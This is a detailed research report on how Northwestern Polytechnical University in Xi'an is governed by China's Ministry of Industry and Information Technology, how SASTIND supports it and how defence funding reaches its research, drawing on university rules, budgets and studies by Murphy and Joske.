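# Northwestern Polytechnical University: control by MIIT, links to SASTIND and defence funding

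## How NPU came to belong to an industry ministry

Northwestern Polytechnical University (NPU; 西北工业大学) is a public research university in Xi'an, the capital of Shaanxi province in north-western China. It has about 28,000 students and specialises in aeronautics, astronautics and marine engineering. It answers to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), a civilian ministry whose responsibilities range from telecommunications to the defence industry, rather than to the Ministry of Education, which oversees most of the country's best-known universities.

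Northwestern Polytechnical University confirms its affiliation with MIIT in its English-language profile, which has data as of January 2026. It describes itself there as "dedicated to serving national defense" and takes credit for supporting the development of weapons. It also lists its academic honours. The Communist Party's Central Committee made it a national key university in 1960. It entered two programmes for building up selected universities, Project 211 in 1995 and Project 985 in 2001, and joined their successor, the Double First-Class programme, in 2017. It belongs to an industry ministry because of how the People's Republic organised its universities in the 1950s.

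### Three predecessors

After Japan invaded in 1937, many universities fled the occupied east for the interior. In 1938, four engineering schools combined at Hanzhong, in the mountains of southern Shaanxi, to form the National Northwestern Institute of Engineering, NPU's oldest predecessor. NPU's *History of NPU* names the four as the Beiyang and Jiaozuo institutes of engineering and the engineering colleges of Northeast University and "Peking University". The last name is a mistranslation of Peiping University (北平大学), a different institution, which is listed in a Chinese lineage chart from NPU's School of Mechanical Engineering. After eight years in Hanzhong, the merged institute moved to Xianyang, near Xi'an.

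NPU's aviation programme began in Nanjing. In 1952 the central leadership combined the aeronautical engineering departments of Jiaotong University, Zhejiang University and the former Central University to serve the new aircraft industry. Huanqiu's *西工大:已培养出歼教1到歼10的众多设计师*, a Chinese news feature on NPU's aircraft designers, dates the opening of the resulting East China Institute of Aeronautics to 8 October 1952. In 1956 the institute moved to Xi'an and took that city's name. NPU's School of Aeronautics describes the institute from then on as a school for higher education in defence science and technology. In 1957 it merged with the Northwestern Institute of Engineering to form NPU.

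NPU's last predecessor was the air force engineering department of the PLA's Military Institute of Engineering in Harbin, in the far north-east. From 1953, the department taught autopilots, aircraft electrical equipment, airborne fire control and gunsights, according to the School of Automation at Northwestern Polytechnical University (2019). Harbin was near the Soviet border, and the authorities broke up the academy as relations with Moscow worsened. Its air force engineers went to NPU in 1970. NPU did not begin as a military academy, and it had been training engineers for the defence industry for over a decade before it absorbed part of one.

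### A university for every ministry

The 1952 merger in Nanjing was part of a nationwide reorganisation of higher education. The Japanese study *50年代初期中国における大学の再編成* (大塚, 1991) describes how colleges and departments were moved between institutions and provinces in order to train people more efficiently and according to plan. The reorganisation followed a Soviet model, which divided higher education into comprehensive universities, industrial universities and specialised colleges, and gave many of the specialised schools to the ministries that would employ their graduates. The ministries of agriculture, health and finance each had their own universities, according to *The Seven Sons of National Defense* (Murphy, 2024), a Harvard paper on NPU and its sister schools. It was therefore normal for aircraft engineers to study at a school that belonged to the defence sector.

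Liu, Zhang and Gao's *The Rough Beginning of Electrostatic Suspended Gyroscope research in China* notes that the defence system built up a very large research organisation of its own in the late 1950s and early 1960s. The organisation needed engineers, and in 1961 the Party leadership put seven schools, including NPU, under the body that directed defence research.

The clearest example of this in practice is Shanghai Jiao Tong University, another of the seven, where the defence science commission went well beyond placing research contracts and had control over how the university was run. The university's chronicle of its Party history, *中共交通大学党史大事记（1925~2007）*, records that on 6 February 1961 the central authorities placed the university "and other schools" under the commission's direct leadership, while the Ministry of Education and the city's Party committee kept a share of the leadership.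 In April Marshal Nie Rongzhen met the university's leaders and some of its professors to give instructions on a "transition towards the military". By December the university was rewriting its teaching under the commission's rules for defence-industry colleges. In 1964 the commission approved a political department on campus.

Later accounts often get the commission's name wrong. Murphy calls it the Commission for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defence (COSTIND), but COSTIND was not created until August 1982. The Chinese characters Murphy prints beside the name are those of an older body, the National Defence Science and Technology Commission, which was founded in 1958 and directed by Marshal Nie. The usual short forms differ by one character, 国防科委 for the older commission and 国防科工委 for COSTIND, and the Shanghai chronicle uses the older one. A decision on the atomic industry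 that the Chinese Communist Party Central Committee (1961) issued that July also supports the older name. Its addressees include the defence science commission, which the English translation places under the PLA, and, separately, a commission for the defence industry.

The correction matters because the seven schools came under a military commission in 1961, while the COSTIND that owned NPU in the 2000s was civilian.

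The 1961 arrangement was also interrupted before then. Shanghai Jiao Tong passed to the Sixth Ministry of Machine Building, the shipbuilding ministry, in February 1970, and Beihang University's *Introduction of School of Astronautics* mentions a change of higher authorities in Beijing that year.

### From COSTIND to MIIT

COSTIND began as a merger of the old defence science commission with two other offices, one under the government and one under the military. Its staff included both soldiers and civilians, and it oversaw weapons research, production and procurement. In 1998 the government split it. The PLA's new General Armament Department took over the military side, and a second, civilian COSTIND, which reported to the State Council (China's cabinet), kept responsibility for the defence industry.

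A year later, in 1999, the State Council removed most universities from the control of ministries other than the Ministry of Education, continuing a move away from the Soviet model that had begun in the early 1980s. Murphy describes a varied set of exceptions. China Foreign Affairs University still reports to the foreign ministry, the University of Science and Technology of China to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and China Women's University to the All-China Women's Federation. The National Ethnic Affairs Commission has six institutions, and the police ministry has its own group. Many lower-level universities report to provincial governments, and the Ministry of Education supervises only 75. NPU's position is therefore unusual but not unique, and belonging to another ministry does not by itself make a university military.

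NPU was one of the exceptions, and COSTIND (国防科工委) was an attentive owner. In a trial scheme, it graded "its" universities on their ideas about education, their management and their teaching staff, including the student–teacher ratio and the share of lecturers with doctorates. An agency that only bought research from the universities would have had little reason to assess these things.

The present arrangement dates from March 2008, when the National People's Congress, China's legislature, approved a plan to restructure the State Council. Under the plan:

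1. COSTIND ceased to exist as a separate commission.
2. The government created MIIT, which took over many of COSTIND's duties, including the administration of its universities.
3. A new agency under MIIT, the State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defence (SASTIND), took on the management of the defence industry. Its first head, Chen Qiufa, had been a deputy director of COSTIND.

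The reform gave SASTIND most of COSTIND's name and its defence-industry work, but gave the universities to the ministry above SASTIND. This is why some English-language writers have wrongly placed NPU under SASTIND instead of under the ministry that controls it.

### Who is who

MIIT is a civilian ministry, and defence is only part of its work. It also regulates telecommunications and software, manages the electronics industry and plans industrial development. The old COSTIND did not have this range of civilian responsibilities. MIIT also has a department for promoting military–civil fusion, the policy of integrating civilian and military science and industry.

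SASTIND is a civilian agency with a military purpose. It covers nuclear weapons, aerospace, aviation, armaments, ships and electronics, and supplying the army is "its top priority", according to an official description that Murphy quotes. It also handles international cooperation on nuclear power and space, and includes the China National Space Administration and the China Atomic Energy Authority.

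The Central Military Commission, chaired by Party general secretary Xi Jinping, commands the PLA. Two of its organs matter to universities: the Equipment Development Department, which is responsible for weapons and equipment, and the Science and Technology Commission, which was established in January 2016 and oversees research on emerging technologies. The Central Military Commission also has its own universities, such as the National University of Defense Technology, but NPU is not one of them.

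China's defence conglomerates are state-owned companies, not part of the armed forces, that build the country's aircraft, missiles, warships, arms and military electronics. *China Defence Universities Tracker* (Joske, 2019), a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, counted twelve leading conglomerates. It also reports how the Chinese agency that oversees secrecy at universities divides the work. The conglomerates handle large projects and bring equipment to market. Research institutes, run by the conglomerates or the military, clear technical bottlenecks and develop key components. Universities work at the frontier of the technology.

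The Ministry of Education, a civilian ministry, does not have an owner's direct authority over NPU, but it is involved in national programmes in which NPU takes part, such as Double First-Class.

No reform up to 2026 has moved NPU out of this structure. MIIT and SASTIND still have the names and relationship they were given in 2008.

### The Seven Sons

Seven universities are directly subordinate to MIIT, and observers inside and outside China informally call them the Seven Sons of National Defence (国防七子). The group's membership differs slightly from that of the seven in 1961.

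| University today | Name on the 1961 list | Under MIIT today |
|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | same | yes |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | same | yes |
| Beihang University | Beijing Aeronautical College | yes |
| Beijing Institute of Technology | Beijing Industrial College | yes |
| Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics | Nanjing Aeronautical College | yes |
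| Shanghai Jiao Tong University | same | no |
| University of Electronic Science and Technology of China | Chengdu Telecommunications and Engineering College | no |
| Harbin Engineering University | not on the list | yes |
| Nanjing University of Science and Technology | not on the list | yes |

Both newcomers have military origins. Harbin Engineering University's computing programme goes back to the naval department of the Harbin academy that gave NPU its air force engineers, and the Nanjing school was once the PLA's Artillery Engineering College. The Chengdu university continued defence work after leaving the list. A military electronics conglomerate has been one of its supervising bodies since 2006, and Joske finds that the university has more in common with the Seven Sons than with a typical Chinese university.

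In June 2017 MIIT organised its seven universities into an alliance known as the "G7". Murphy found little trace of it in later years and its purpose remains unclear, so little can be concluded from it.

Joske argues that "defence universities" would be a more accurate term for the seven than "civilian universities", while Murphy places them between civilian universities and purely military academies. MIIT's own planning gives considerable support to Joske's view. *部属高校教育事业发展规划（2016-2020年）* (2016), the ministry's five-year plan for its universities, makes service to national defence the foundation of their development. It also reports that nearly 60,000 of their graduates went into the defence system between 2011 and 2015, about 35% of those who went straight into jobs. Joske's figure for 2017 and 2018 is slightly lower, at just under 30% of employed graduates.

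Even so, by the same numbers, around two-thirds of those who took jobs went elsewhere. The ministry's target for 2020 was for at least 65% of graduates to work in defence, industry or communications, which fits an industry ministry with a large civilian portfolio better than it fits an army. NPU also publishes openly and with foreigners. Roughly a quarter of its English-language science and engineering papers from 2013 to 2022 were international work, the highest share of the seven in Murphy's count. Such a count would miss classified research, so it is some evidence of NPU's openness but very little evidence of how much defence work it does.

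### Military–civil fusion

Much foreign writing about these universities treats them as products of military–civil fusion. Joske defines the policy as maximising links between the military and the civilian sector to build both economic and military strength. Hu Jintao promoted it in 2007, and Xi Jinping later raised it to a national strategy and took personal charge of the Party commission that directs it. Policies with similar aims date back to the founding of the People's Republic.

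NPU was training engineers for the defence industry half a century before Hu took up the policy of fusion, and it came under a military commission in 1961. More recently, fusion has affected other universities, as SASTIND signed agreements to support dozens that belong to other bodies. In its 2016 plan, MIIT warned its own universities that others were moving into defence research and that competition was growing fiercer.

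## Who controls NPU: MIIT, SASTIND and Double First-Class status

MIIT controls NPU but does not make every senior appointment there. Their relationship is called 直属 (direct subordination), under which the ministry funds the university, takes part in appointing its leaders, and guides and approves its work.

NPU is also often described as "jointly constructed with SASTIND" and "Double First-Class", neither of which denotes ownership. Joint construction (共建) is an agreement under which an additional government body supports a university that usually belongs to another. Double First-Class is a national programme that NPU joined in 2017.

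### Direct subordination to MIIT

NPU receives its basic funding through MIIT. Murphy found that the ministry's 2022 budget lists the Seven Sons among 70 "second-tier budget units" (二级预算单位), which sit one level below the ministry in its accounts. Murphy assumes the sums are significant because the ministry is large. NPU's inclusion does not show how much it receives or how much of that money pays for defence work.

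MIIT's role in appointments depends on the post. NPU gained a new Party secretary, Li Yanrong, and a new president, Song Baowei, in early 2023. MIIT attended the meetings that announced them, but a Chinese news headline credited Song's appointment to "central approval" (中央批准), which suggests that the national leadership approved it. MIIT itself appointed a vice-president, Hou Chengyi.

Murphy compared these three posts at all seven schools. Beihang and the Beijing Institute of Technology follow the same pattern as NPU. At Harbin Engineering University and the two Nanjing schools, MIIT decided all three appointments. Murphy also lists MIIT as having chosen the president of the Harbin Institute of Technology, but the article cited there is about the same person's earlier promotion to executive vice-president, so it does not establish who made the later appointment. MIIT therefore seems to have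 less say over who leads NPU than it does at some of the smaller schools.

University yearbooks give some idea of how the ministry handles the appointments it does make. In the 2018 yearbook of Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, an entry for 15 May records that MIIT's Party leadership confirmed two vice-presidents after they had served a probationary period and passed an assessment. NPU's 2014 yearbook has a related entry for 5 June. MIIT's personnel and education department had entrusted NPU's own Party committee with holding a meeting on appointments, and all the university's leaders attended, along with the assistants to the president. (Murphy's English version has "vice presidents" in place of the assistants.)

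The same yearbook's entry for 14 January describes a visit by Li Li, deputy director of MIIT's science and technology department, to look into NPU's work on innovation. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, came too. The commission does not own NPU, so a visit of this kind is weak evidence of control.

Northwestern Polytechnical University's *西北工业大学2022年纪检监察工作要点* (2022) is the annual plan of the body that enforces Party discipline on campus. It commits that body to carrying out the requirements of MIIT's 2022 meeting on Party governance and those of the national and Shaanxi discipline commissions. NPU therefore takes instructions from both its ministry and a Party hierarchy that includes the province.

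### The ministry's powers in a university charter

A Chinese university's charter sets out who runs it and what they may do. Under the 2015 charter of Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, one of NPU's sister schools, the state is the university's sponsor (举办者). The State Council department for industry and information technology (MIIT) manages the university directly, and the education ministry provides professional guidance and management.

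Under the charter, the sponsor and the supervising department can:

- examine, appoint and remove the university's leaders
- change the educational resources they allocate to it
- assess the quality of its teaching
- approve matters that need the sponsor's consent, including a new campus
- decide to divide, merge or close it.

They must also fund the university, protect its freedom of research and respect the autonomy the law gives it. MIIT reviewed the charter and the education ministry approved it. SASTIND does not appear in the text. These articles bind only the Nanjing university, so they indicate the kind of authority MIIT holds over its schools but do not prove the exact terms at NPU.

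NPU's Party committee holds day-to-day authority inside the university. At the university in Nanjing, the Party committee's standing committee decides collectively on major policies, important appointments, large projects and large sums of money, and the president runs the university under the Party committee's leadership. NPU has the same system. Its *西北工业大学2022年工作要点* (2022), a list of the year's priorities approved by the Party committee's standing committee, calls for strict application of NPU's rules on the president's responsibility under Party leadership. According to NPU's *2023-2024学年本科教学质量报告* (2024), a report on undergraduate teaching, the Party committee sets the direction and makes decisions, while the president takes charge of educating students.

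Party leadership does not distinguish NPU from civilian universities. Xi'an Technological University, which belongs to Shaanxi province, has the same arrangement.

Outside China, the World Higher Education Database entry *Northwestern Polytechnical University Xibei Gongye Daxue (NPU)* also lists MIIT as NPU's main administrative body.

### Joint construction

Joint construction began as a reform of civilian education. In the early 1990s, the forerunner of the education ministry agreed with Guangdong province to jointly construct two universities, and the idea appeared in national education policy by 1995. Central ministries and local governments had been running separate sets of schools, and reformers wanted them to run schools together. Murphy adds that one early goal was apparently to develop universities in the poorer central and western regions. The practice spread after 1999, when most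 ministries stopped directly supervising their universities.

Partners in joint construction need not have any connection to defence. In 2011, central government bodies were jointly constructing 39 universities with local governments, and SASTIND was a partner in only four. Other partners included the ministries of agriculture and health and the office for overseas Chinese affairs. Shantou University in Guangdong has a private partner, the Li Ka Shing Foundation, which jointly constructs it with the education ministry and the province under a 2012 decision recorded in the university's 2023 charter.

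Joske explains that SASTIND uses its agreements to create "universities with national defence characteristics". It helps universities set up defence laboratories, funds defence-related research areas and makes it easier for universities to join military projects. One partner university reported that SASTIND planned to support five to eight defence disciplines and one or two defence laboratories at each university by 2020, though Joske thought the agency was unlikely to meet this target in full. Another expected about ¥7 million for each discipline. Universities apply to SASTIND for approval of these disciplines, and Joske counted at least 280 approvals at 53 universities since 2015.

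Joske identified 101 agreements since 1999 between SASTIND, or its predecessor COSTIND, and other agencies. They cover 61 universities that belong to those other agencies. Some universities have several agreements. The University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, for example, has been the subject of three between the defence agency and the education ministry since 2000. Of the 101 agreements, 57 came in the five years before Joske's 2019 study, including at least 38 in 2016.

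Joske's list is titled "Universities supervised by SASTIND", which makes the relation sound closer than it is. The list includes Peking and Tsinghua universities, which answer to the education ministry. Joske acknowledges in a note that this ministry and provincial or municipal governments mainly supervise the listed universities.

Xi'an Technological University is an example of joint construction alongside another body's ownership. It opened in 1955 as a school supporting the arms industry and came under a series of machine-building and ordnance ministries. In 1999 it moved to joint construction by the central and local governments, with Shaanxi mainly in charge. The preamble to its amended charter lists four joint constructors: the Shaanxi government, SASTIND, and two state-owned arms makers, China North Industries Group and China South Industries Group.

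Under the charter's articles, however, only the province is the sponsor. The sponsor decides whether to establish, alter or close the university, determines its leadership system, and supervises its development. The articles give no such powers to SASTIND or the arms makers, whose influence is more visible in the university's mission of training specialists for the regional economy and the defence industry.

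### Is NPU jointly constructed with SASTIND?

NPU is often described as "co-built" with SASTIND. Murphy and Joske both examined joint construction, but neither gives a date, signatories or terms for an agreement covering NPU, and NPU is not among Joske's 61 universities.

NPU's absence from that list doesn't rule out an agreement, because Joske counted agreements about universities that belong to other agencies. Harbin Engineering University is not on the list either, yet it had an agreement. Murphy reports that COSTIND, the education ministry, the Heilongjiang provincial government and the Chinese navy jointly constructed it in 2007. COSTIND already owned the university, so an owner can sign a joint-construction agreement for its own university to bring in other supporters.

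NPU may have had a similar agreement under COSTIND, perhaps with the education ministry, Shaanxi and the city of Xi'an. If so, COSTIND would have signed as NPU's owner, and the agreement would be evidence of the other parties' support. It would not show that SASTIND helps run NPU today, because COSTIND's universities moved to MIIT in 2008.

SASTIND has distinguished NPU from the universities it jointly constructs. In a 2016 statement about its plans for the next five years, which Murphy quotes in Chinese, the agency said it would concentrate its support on seven "military engineering universities" (军工院校), and named NPU as one of them. It would also keep supporting universities jointly constructed with ministries and provinces, through defence disciplines, innovation bases and basic research, but would carry out a mid-term evaluation only of these jointly constructed universities. The distinction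 is clear in the Chinese but less clear in Murphy's English translation.

The available evidence therefore favours describing NPU as directly subordinate to MIIT and supported by SASTIND, rather than "co-built" with SASTIND. The term "co-built" refers to the agency's relationships with universities such as Xi'an Technological University, and these are legally looser and in most cases much newer.

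### How much influence SASTIND has

Some researchers have gone further and placed the Seven Sons directly under SASTIND. Fedasiuk and Weinstein did so in a 2020 report on the defence workforce for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET revised the report on 5 March 2024 to give the schools' affiliation as MIIT. According to Murphy, it did so after seeing the evidence in his paper. A 2024 RAND study by Harting and colleagues contains the same error.

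Only one of the Chinese primary sources Murphy reviewed, a web page from a research centre at Nanjing University of Science and Technology, placed the seven schools under SASTIND. All the others placed them under MIIT. Within MIIT, one deputy minister oversees SASTIND and another handles communication with universities.

The correction concerns only who administers the schools. CSET kept its finding that the Seven Sons are important feeders for China's military and defence industry.

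SASTIND's role at NPU is less clear. Murphy considers its involvement in the seven schools "apparently substantial" but could not establish what its support consists of. Mulvenon and Tyroler-Cooper (2009) had earlier inferred that the agency was at least involved in running the schools, because its director, Chen Qiufa, had visited two of them in early 2009. This inference is weak, because SASTIND had an interest in the universities' research whether or not it helped run them, and officials from other bodies also visit, as those from the planning agency did at NPU.

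SASTIND may have more direct influence over NPU through its leadership. A ministry page in Murphy's references lists Zhang Kejian, then the head of SASTIND, as a deputy minister of MIIT and a member of its Party leadership group. The same group confirmed the two vice-presidents in Nanjing. If it also confirms NPU's vice-presidents, SASTIND's head has sat on the body that chooses them. That seat would give SASTIND a voice in decisions about NPU, although the ministry still makes them.

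SASTIND can also influence NPU without any role in its administration, because a university that depends on an agency for projects has good reason to follow its priorities. SASTIND's research plans provide funding, and it supervises the most prestigious class of defence laboratory with the PLA.

### Double First-Class status

Double First-Class (双一流) is a civilian education programme run by the Ministry of Education, the Ministry of Finance and the National Development and Reform Commission, not by SASTIND or the PLA. It selects some universities as future world-class institutions and others for particular disciplines.

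In 2019, the School of Automation at Northwestern Polytechnical University (NPU) described NPU as a class A university under the Double First-Class programme. Class A was the higher of the two classes of world-class universities in the programme's first round. The school also placed its main field, control science and engineering, in an "information" cluster of disciplines that NPU was developing under the programme. NPU's priorities for 2022 refer to a new round of Double First-Class construction, and its 2024 teaching report still treats the programme as a central goal.

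Double First-Class status brings special funds as well as prestige. In the 2024 report, Northwestern Polytechnical University says it directs these funds towards educating students, giving priority to basic teaching conditions and public services. A report on teaching would naturally emphasise such uses, and the statement does not rule out spending on research.

The argument for treating the status as a military link rests mainly on guidelines that the three government bodies issued in August 2018. In passages Joske quotes, the bodies called on universities to integrate into "the military–civil fusion system" and to "advance the two-way transfer and transformation of military and civilian technological achievements". Joske concludes that military–civil fusion, the improvement of China's universities and international research collaboration are becoming inseparable.

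The guidelines are good evidence of what the government wanted from the selected universities, but not of what any one of them does, because the government made the same request of universities with very different histories and specialities. Three universities in Xi'an show how weakly the labels are related.

| University | Who runs it | Joint construction | National Double First-Class status |
|---|---|---|---|
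| NPU | MIIT | No agreement with SASTIND recorded by Murphy or Joske | Yes, as a world-class university |
| Xi'an Technological University | Shaanxi province | Shaanxi, SASTIND and two arms makers | No, only a provincial version |
| Northwest University | Shaanxi province | Education ministry and Shaanxi, since 2009 | Yes, for a discipline |

Northwest University, the most useful comparison, is jointly constructed and has been in the Double First-Class programme since 2017, according to its 2021 charter, but SASTIND is not its partner and it is not on Joske's list. Xi'an Technological University has formal ties to SASTIND and the arms industry but lacks Double First-Class status. A reader who used that status to identify defence universities would therefore choose the wrong one.

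The documents universities write for the programme can still be informative. Beihang's Double First-Class plan, which Joske cites, reveals far more about the university's military role than its place in the programme does. The plan reports that 51% of Beihang's 2016 doctoral graduates went into the defence system and that roughly 60% of its research budget goes to defence research.

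## How defence money reaches NPU, and how much of its research it pays for

Defence money reaches NPU through government research plans, the armed forces and contracts with companies. NPU's finance rules do not group this money into one category, so the total is hard to measure from outside. The nearest estimate is Joske's, which put defence at about half of the research spending of the Seven Sons, the group of MIIT universities that includes NPU. In that discussion, Joske gives percentages for the Harbin Institute of Technology and Beihang University, but not for NPU.

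### Vertical and horizontal funding

NPU's current rules on research money, *西北工业大学科研经费管理办法* (2024), took effect in July 2024. They sort the money by how it arrives:

- **Vertical funding** (纵向) comes directly or indirectly from central or local government budgets. NPU obtains it by taking on projects, alone or with partners, under official research plans.
- **Horizontal funding** (横向) comes from clients who commission NPU on the market, outside government plans. They pay for technology development, advice, services or the transfer of technology.

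Neither term indicates whether the work is military. A grant for pure mathematics is vertical, and so is a project for the navy.

NPU then divides vertical funding according to how each project pays its overheads. Defence money appears in all three of the resulting categories.

| Category | How the project pays overheads | Defence money it includes | Civilian money it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
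| Vertical class I | Indirect costs, budgeted separately from direct costs | A "military-industry key research plan" (军工重点研究计划) | National key research programme; natural and social science foundations |
| Vertical class II | A management fee within the project's estimated cost | Plans and projects of SASTIND, the Central Military Commission's organs and the services; major defence projects | International cooperation; Xi'an's social science fund |
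| Lump-sum | A flat 10% management fee | Lump-sum projects from military channels (军口包干类) | Some national science foundation grants; Shaanxi's basic research plan |

Class II has the longest list of defence funders. It covers the military-industry research plans that SASTIND manages and major special projects in the defence field. It also covers defence research and trial-production projects under the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission and Equipment Development Department, and under the individual services of the PLA.

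However, class II also includes research plans from MIIT and other departments, and grants that research platforms award from their open funds. Treating all class II money as defence money would therefore count a social science project for the city of Xi'an and miss the defence projects in class I and the lump-sum category.

Classes I and II differ in how their costs are budgeted. A class I budget lists equipment, research operations and labour as direct costs, while performance pay for the project team comes out of indirect costs. A class II budget is more like a manufacturer's, with estimated costs for materials, outsourced work, fuel, depreciation and pay, and it includes performance pay for NPU's own staff. NPU already used the two classes in its 2016 rules, which the 2024 version replaced.

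### How a university wins a SASTIND project

SASTIND's research money comes through competitive applications. A Beijing Institute of Technology guide (2022) sets out the procedure at one of NPU's sister schools:

1. The university's research office collects suggestions for topics and sends them to SASTIND.
2. SASTIND assesses the suggestions and publishes a guide to the projects it wants.
3. Researchers write proposals. The finance department checks the budgets, and the research office submits the proposals formally.
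4. SASTIND has an evaluation body review the proposals, then chooses the projects.
5. The university draws up a detailed task document for each project, which SASTIND also reviews.

Project teams then submit annual plans and summaries. SASTIND accepts a finished project only after it passes a financial audit and tests of whether it met its technical targets.

Universities have a chance in the first step to influence what SASTIND pays for, but SASTIND closely controls individual projects in the later steps. NPU divides the internal work in a similar way, with its science and technology office managing applications and contracts and its finance department checking budgets.

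SASTIND funds more than weapons research. The Beijing guide lists plans for civil space research and the reprocessing of spent nuclear fuel, as well as basic defence research, components for military products, and work on engines, propellants and explosives. Whether the civil space projects count as defence research therefore depends on whether research is classified by its funder or its purpose.

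### What NPU keeps from a project

NPU takes a share of the funding for most research projects to cover its overheads. On a class II project worth ¥10 million, with no partner institutions to pay and no fee rate set by the funder, NPU charges its default management fee of 10%, or ¥1 million. The university keeps 70% of the fee, 20% goes to the school or institute that does the work, and 10% goes to the project team for its own management costs.

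Now suppose that a company commissions ¥10 million of scientific work under a horizontal contract. NPU calculates the fee on the contract's value before tax, at rates that fall as the contract gets larger. The university takes:

- 10% of the first ¥1 million, or ¥100,000
- 9% of the next ¥4 million, or ¥360,000
- 8% of the remaining ¥5 million, or ¥400,000.

The school takes 4% of the first ¥5 million and 2% of the rest, which comes to ¥300,000. Another 0.5% of the whole contract goes into a risk fund.

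| Recipient | Class II project (¥) | Horizontal contract (¥) |
|---|---:|---:|
| University | 700,000 | 860,000 |
| School or institute | 200,000 | 300,000 |
| Project team | 100,000 | 0 |
| Risk fund | 0 | 50,000 |
| **Total fee** | **1,000,000** | **1,210,000** |

NPU's central administration therefore earns more from the company's contract than from the class II project, even if that project is for the PLA. It would earn the same ¥700,000 from a lump-sum science project, military or civilian. The fee schedule gives the administration no special financial reason to prefer defence work, though the administration may have other reasons.

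The example may not hold for the largest programmes, because NPU decides case by case how to divide the fees from major projects. Schools can also reduce their share of the fee on horizontal contracts.

A project's category also affects how long its team can keep unspent money. Once a vertical project passes its final review, any surplus normally goes into a fund for the project leader's further research. The team has 24 months, starting the following year, to spend it before the university takes over what remains. Surpluses from horizontal contracts go into a similar fund, but the rules set no deadline for spending them.

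### Why a defence company's contract may not count as defence funding

China's defence conglomerates can commission research commercially, as other companies do. If an aircraft maker pays NPU from its own funds to test a wing design, the contract meets the definition of horizontal funding. NPU would put it in the same category as a contract from a civilian carmaker, even if the wing were for a fighter.

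The same aircraft maker might instead lead a project under a government plan and pass some of the money on to NPU. That money could count as vertical, because the 2024 definition includes funds that come "indirectly" from government budgets. The definition in the 2016 rules mentioned joint projects but not indirect funding. NPU's science and technology office decides each project's category.

If NPU licensed a patent to an arms maker, it would handle the payment under its separate rules on commercialising research. *西北工业大学收入管理办法* (March 2025), NPU's revenue rules, classes such payments as "other income", along with items such as written-off debts that NPU later recovers.

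An outsider who has only the category totals cannot calculate NPU's defence funding. NPU itself would have to go through its projects one by one, picking out the defence projects in each vertical category and adding the military work among its horizontal contracts and licences. Its science and technology office reviews the contracts, so it should have most of the information needed.

### How large is the defence share?

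A defence share is a fraction, and both parts of it need a definition. The numerator could be:

- money from defence funders, meaning SASTIND, the Central Military Commission and the services
- money for military work, whoever pays for it, including the conglomerates.

Joske estimates the share of a university's research spending that defence pays for, so "about half" does not mean half of its research income or half of its entire budget.

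Joske reports that the Seven Sons spent ¥13.79 billion on research in 2016. If half of that went to defence, the defence part came to about ¥6.9 billion. The estimates for individual universities vary considerably:

| University | Defence share of research spending | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Beihang University | roughly 60% | not stated |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | 52% (¥1.973 billion) | 2018 |
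| University of Electronic Science and Technology of China | about 30% | 2015 |

The last of these is not one of the Seven Sons. Joske also cites a Chinese study which estimated that more than half of the academics at the Seven Sons had taken part in defence projects. That is consistent with defence providing a large share of research funding, but the figure is a share of academics, not of money. An academic who worked on one small defence project would count as much as the head of a missile programme.

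The group figure does not necessarily apply to NPU. Joske gives separate percentages for only two of the seven universities, and the group estimate may depend heavily on them. Both are also large. Harbin's 52% implies a total research budget of about ¥3.8 billion in 2018, almost twice the average for the seven in 2016. The defence share for the whole group could therefore be close to half even if the share at some smaller members is well below that. In its account of defence research, the study gives only one sum for NPU, the cumulative funding of a drone laboratory, which is not enough to estimate the defence share of NPU's research funding.

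NPU is under the same ministry as Harbin and Beihang and has similar strengths in aerospace, so it would not be surprising if defence money paid for around half of its research. But this is a guess based on its peers, and 35% or 65% would be hard to rule out on the same evidence.

The estimates are also old. Harbin's 2026 budget for science and technology is ¥8.51 billion, more than double the research budget implied by the 2018 figure. The two amounts may not cover quite the same things, but with growth this large, the defence share could easily have risen or fallen.

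### What the published accounts leave out

MIIT's universities publish annual budgets and final accounts, which are a possible source of more recent figures. The accounts include a category called "national defence expenditure" (国防支出), but the amount reported under it can be very small. In its final accounts for 2025, Beihang University (北京航空航天大学, 2026) reported spending ¥400,600 under this heading, about 0.004% of its total spending of ¥10.09 billion.

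The defence line clearly does not capture Beihang's defence research. The money is much more likely to be in "science and technology expenditure", for which Beihang published a single total of ¥5.11 billion. If 60% of that still went to defence, the amount would be about ¥3.1 billion, more than 7,000 times the figure on the defence line.

The 2026 budgets of Beihang, Beijing Institute of Technology (北京理工大学, 2026) and Harbin Institute of Technology (哈尔滨工业大学, 2026) follow the same pattern. The last two budgets have no defence line.

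| University, 2026 budget | Headline total (¥ billion) | Planned spending in the year (¥ billion) | Science and technology (¥ billion) | "National defence" line |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Beihang | 17.02 | 12.51 | 6.26 | ¥2.25 million |
| Beijing Institute of Technology | 17.91 | 12.31 | 6.59 | none |
| Harbin Institute of Technology | 25.88 | 16.26 | 8.51 | none |

The headline totals are larger than the year's planned spending because they include money the universities expect to carry over to the next year. According to Beihang's 2026 budget, its carry-over is mainly funding for research projects still under way. Comparing one university's headline total with another's annual spending would therefore be misleading.

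Science and technology accounts for between 50% and 54% of planned spending at each of the three universities. If Harbin's 2018 defence share of 52% still applied to its science and technology budget, defence research would make up a little over a quarter of its total spending. The defence share therefore looks about half as large when measured against total spending instead of science and technology spending.

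The three universities give no breakdown of their science and technology spending, though they itemise much smaller amounts. Harbin has a separate line for ¥19,400 of spending on radio and communications regulation, but gives its ¥8.51 billion for science and technology as one number. None of them explains why. Secrecy is a plausible reason, since a breakdown by programme could reveal the scale of military work, but the total also covers much civilian research.

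Direct government appropriations cover only about 5% of planned science and technology spending at Beihang, 9% at Harbin and 12% at Beijing Institute of Technology. In Beihang's 2025 accounts, 86% of the ¥5.68 billion in income for science and technology was 事业收入, or income from the university's own teaching and research activities.

That label can be misleading too, because not all of the income is commercial. Under NPU's revenue rules, it includes government research money that reaches the university from outside its normal budget chain, as well as payments for joint research and consulting. Money that comes through that chain, in which MIIT is NPU's budget authority, counts as a government appropriation. NPU's budget rules of December 2024 (*西北工业大学预算管理办法*) put vertical and horizontal research income under the same heading, so a PLA project and a commercial contract can end up in the same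 published total.

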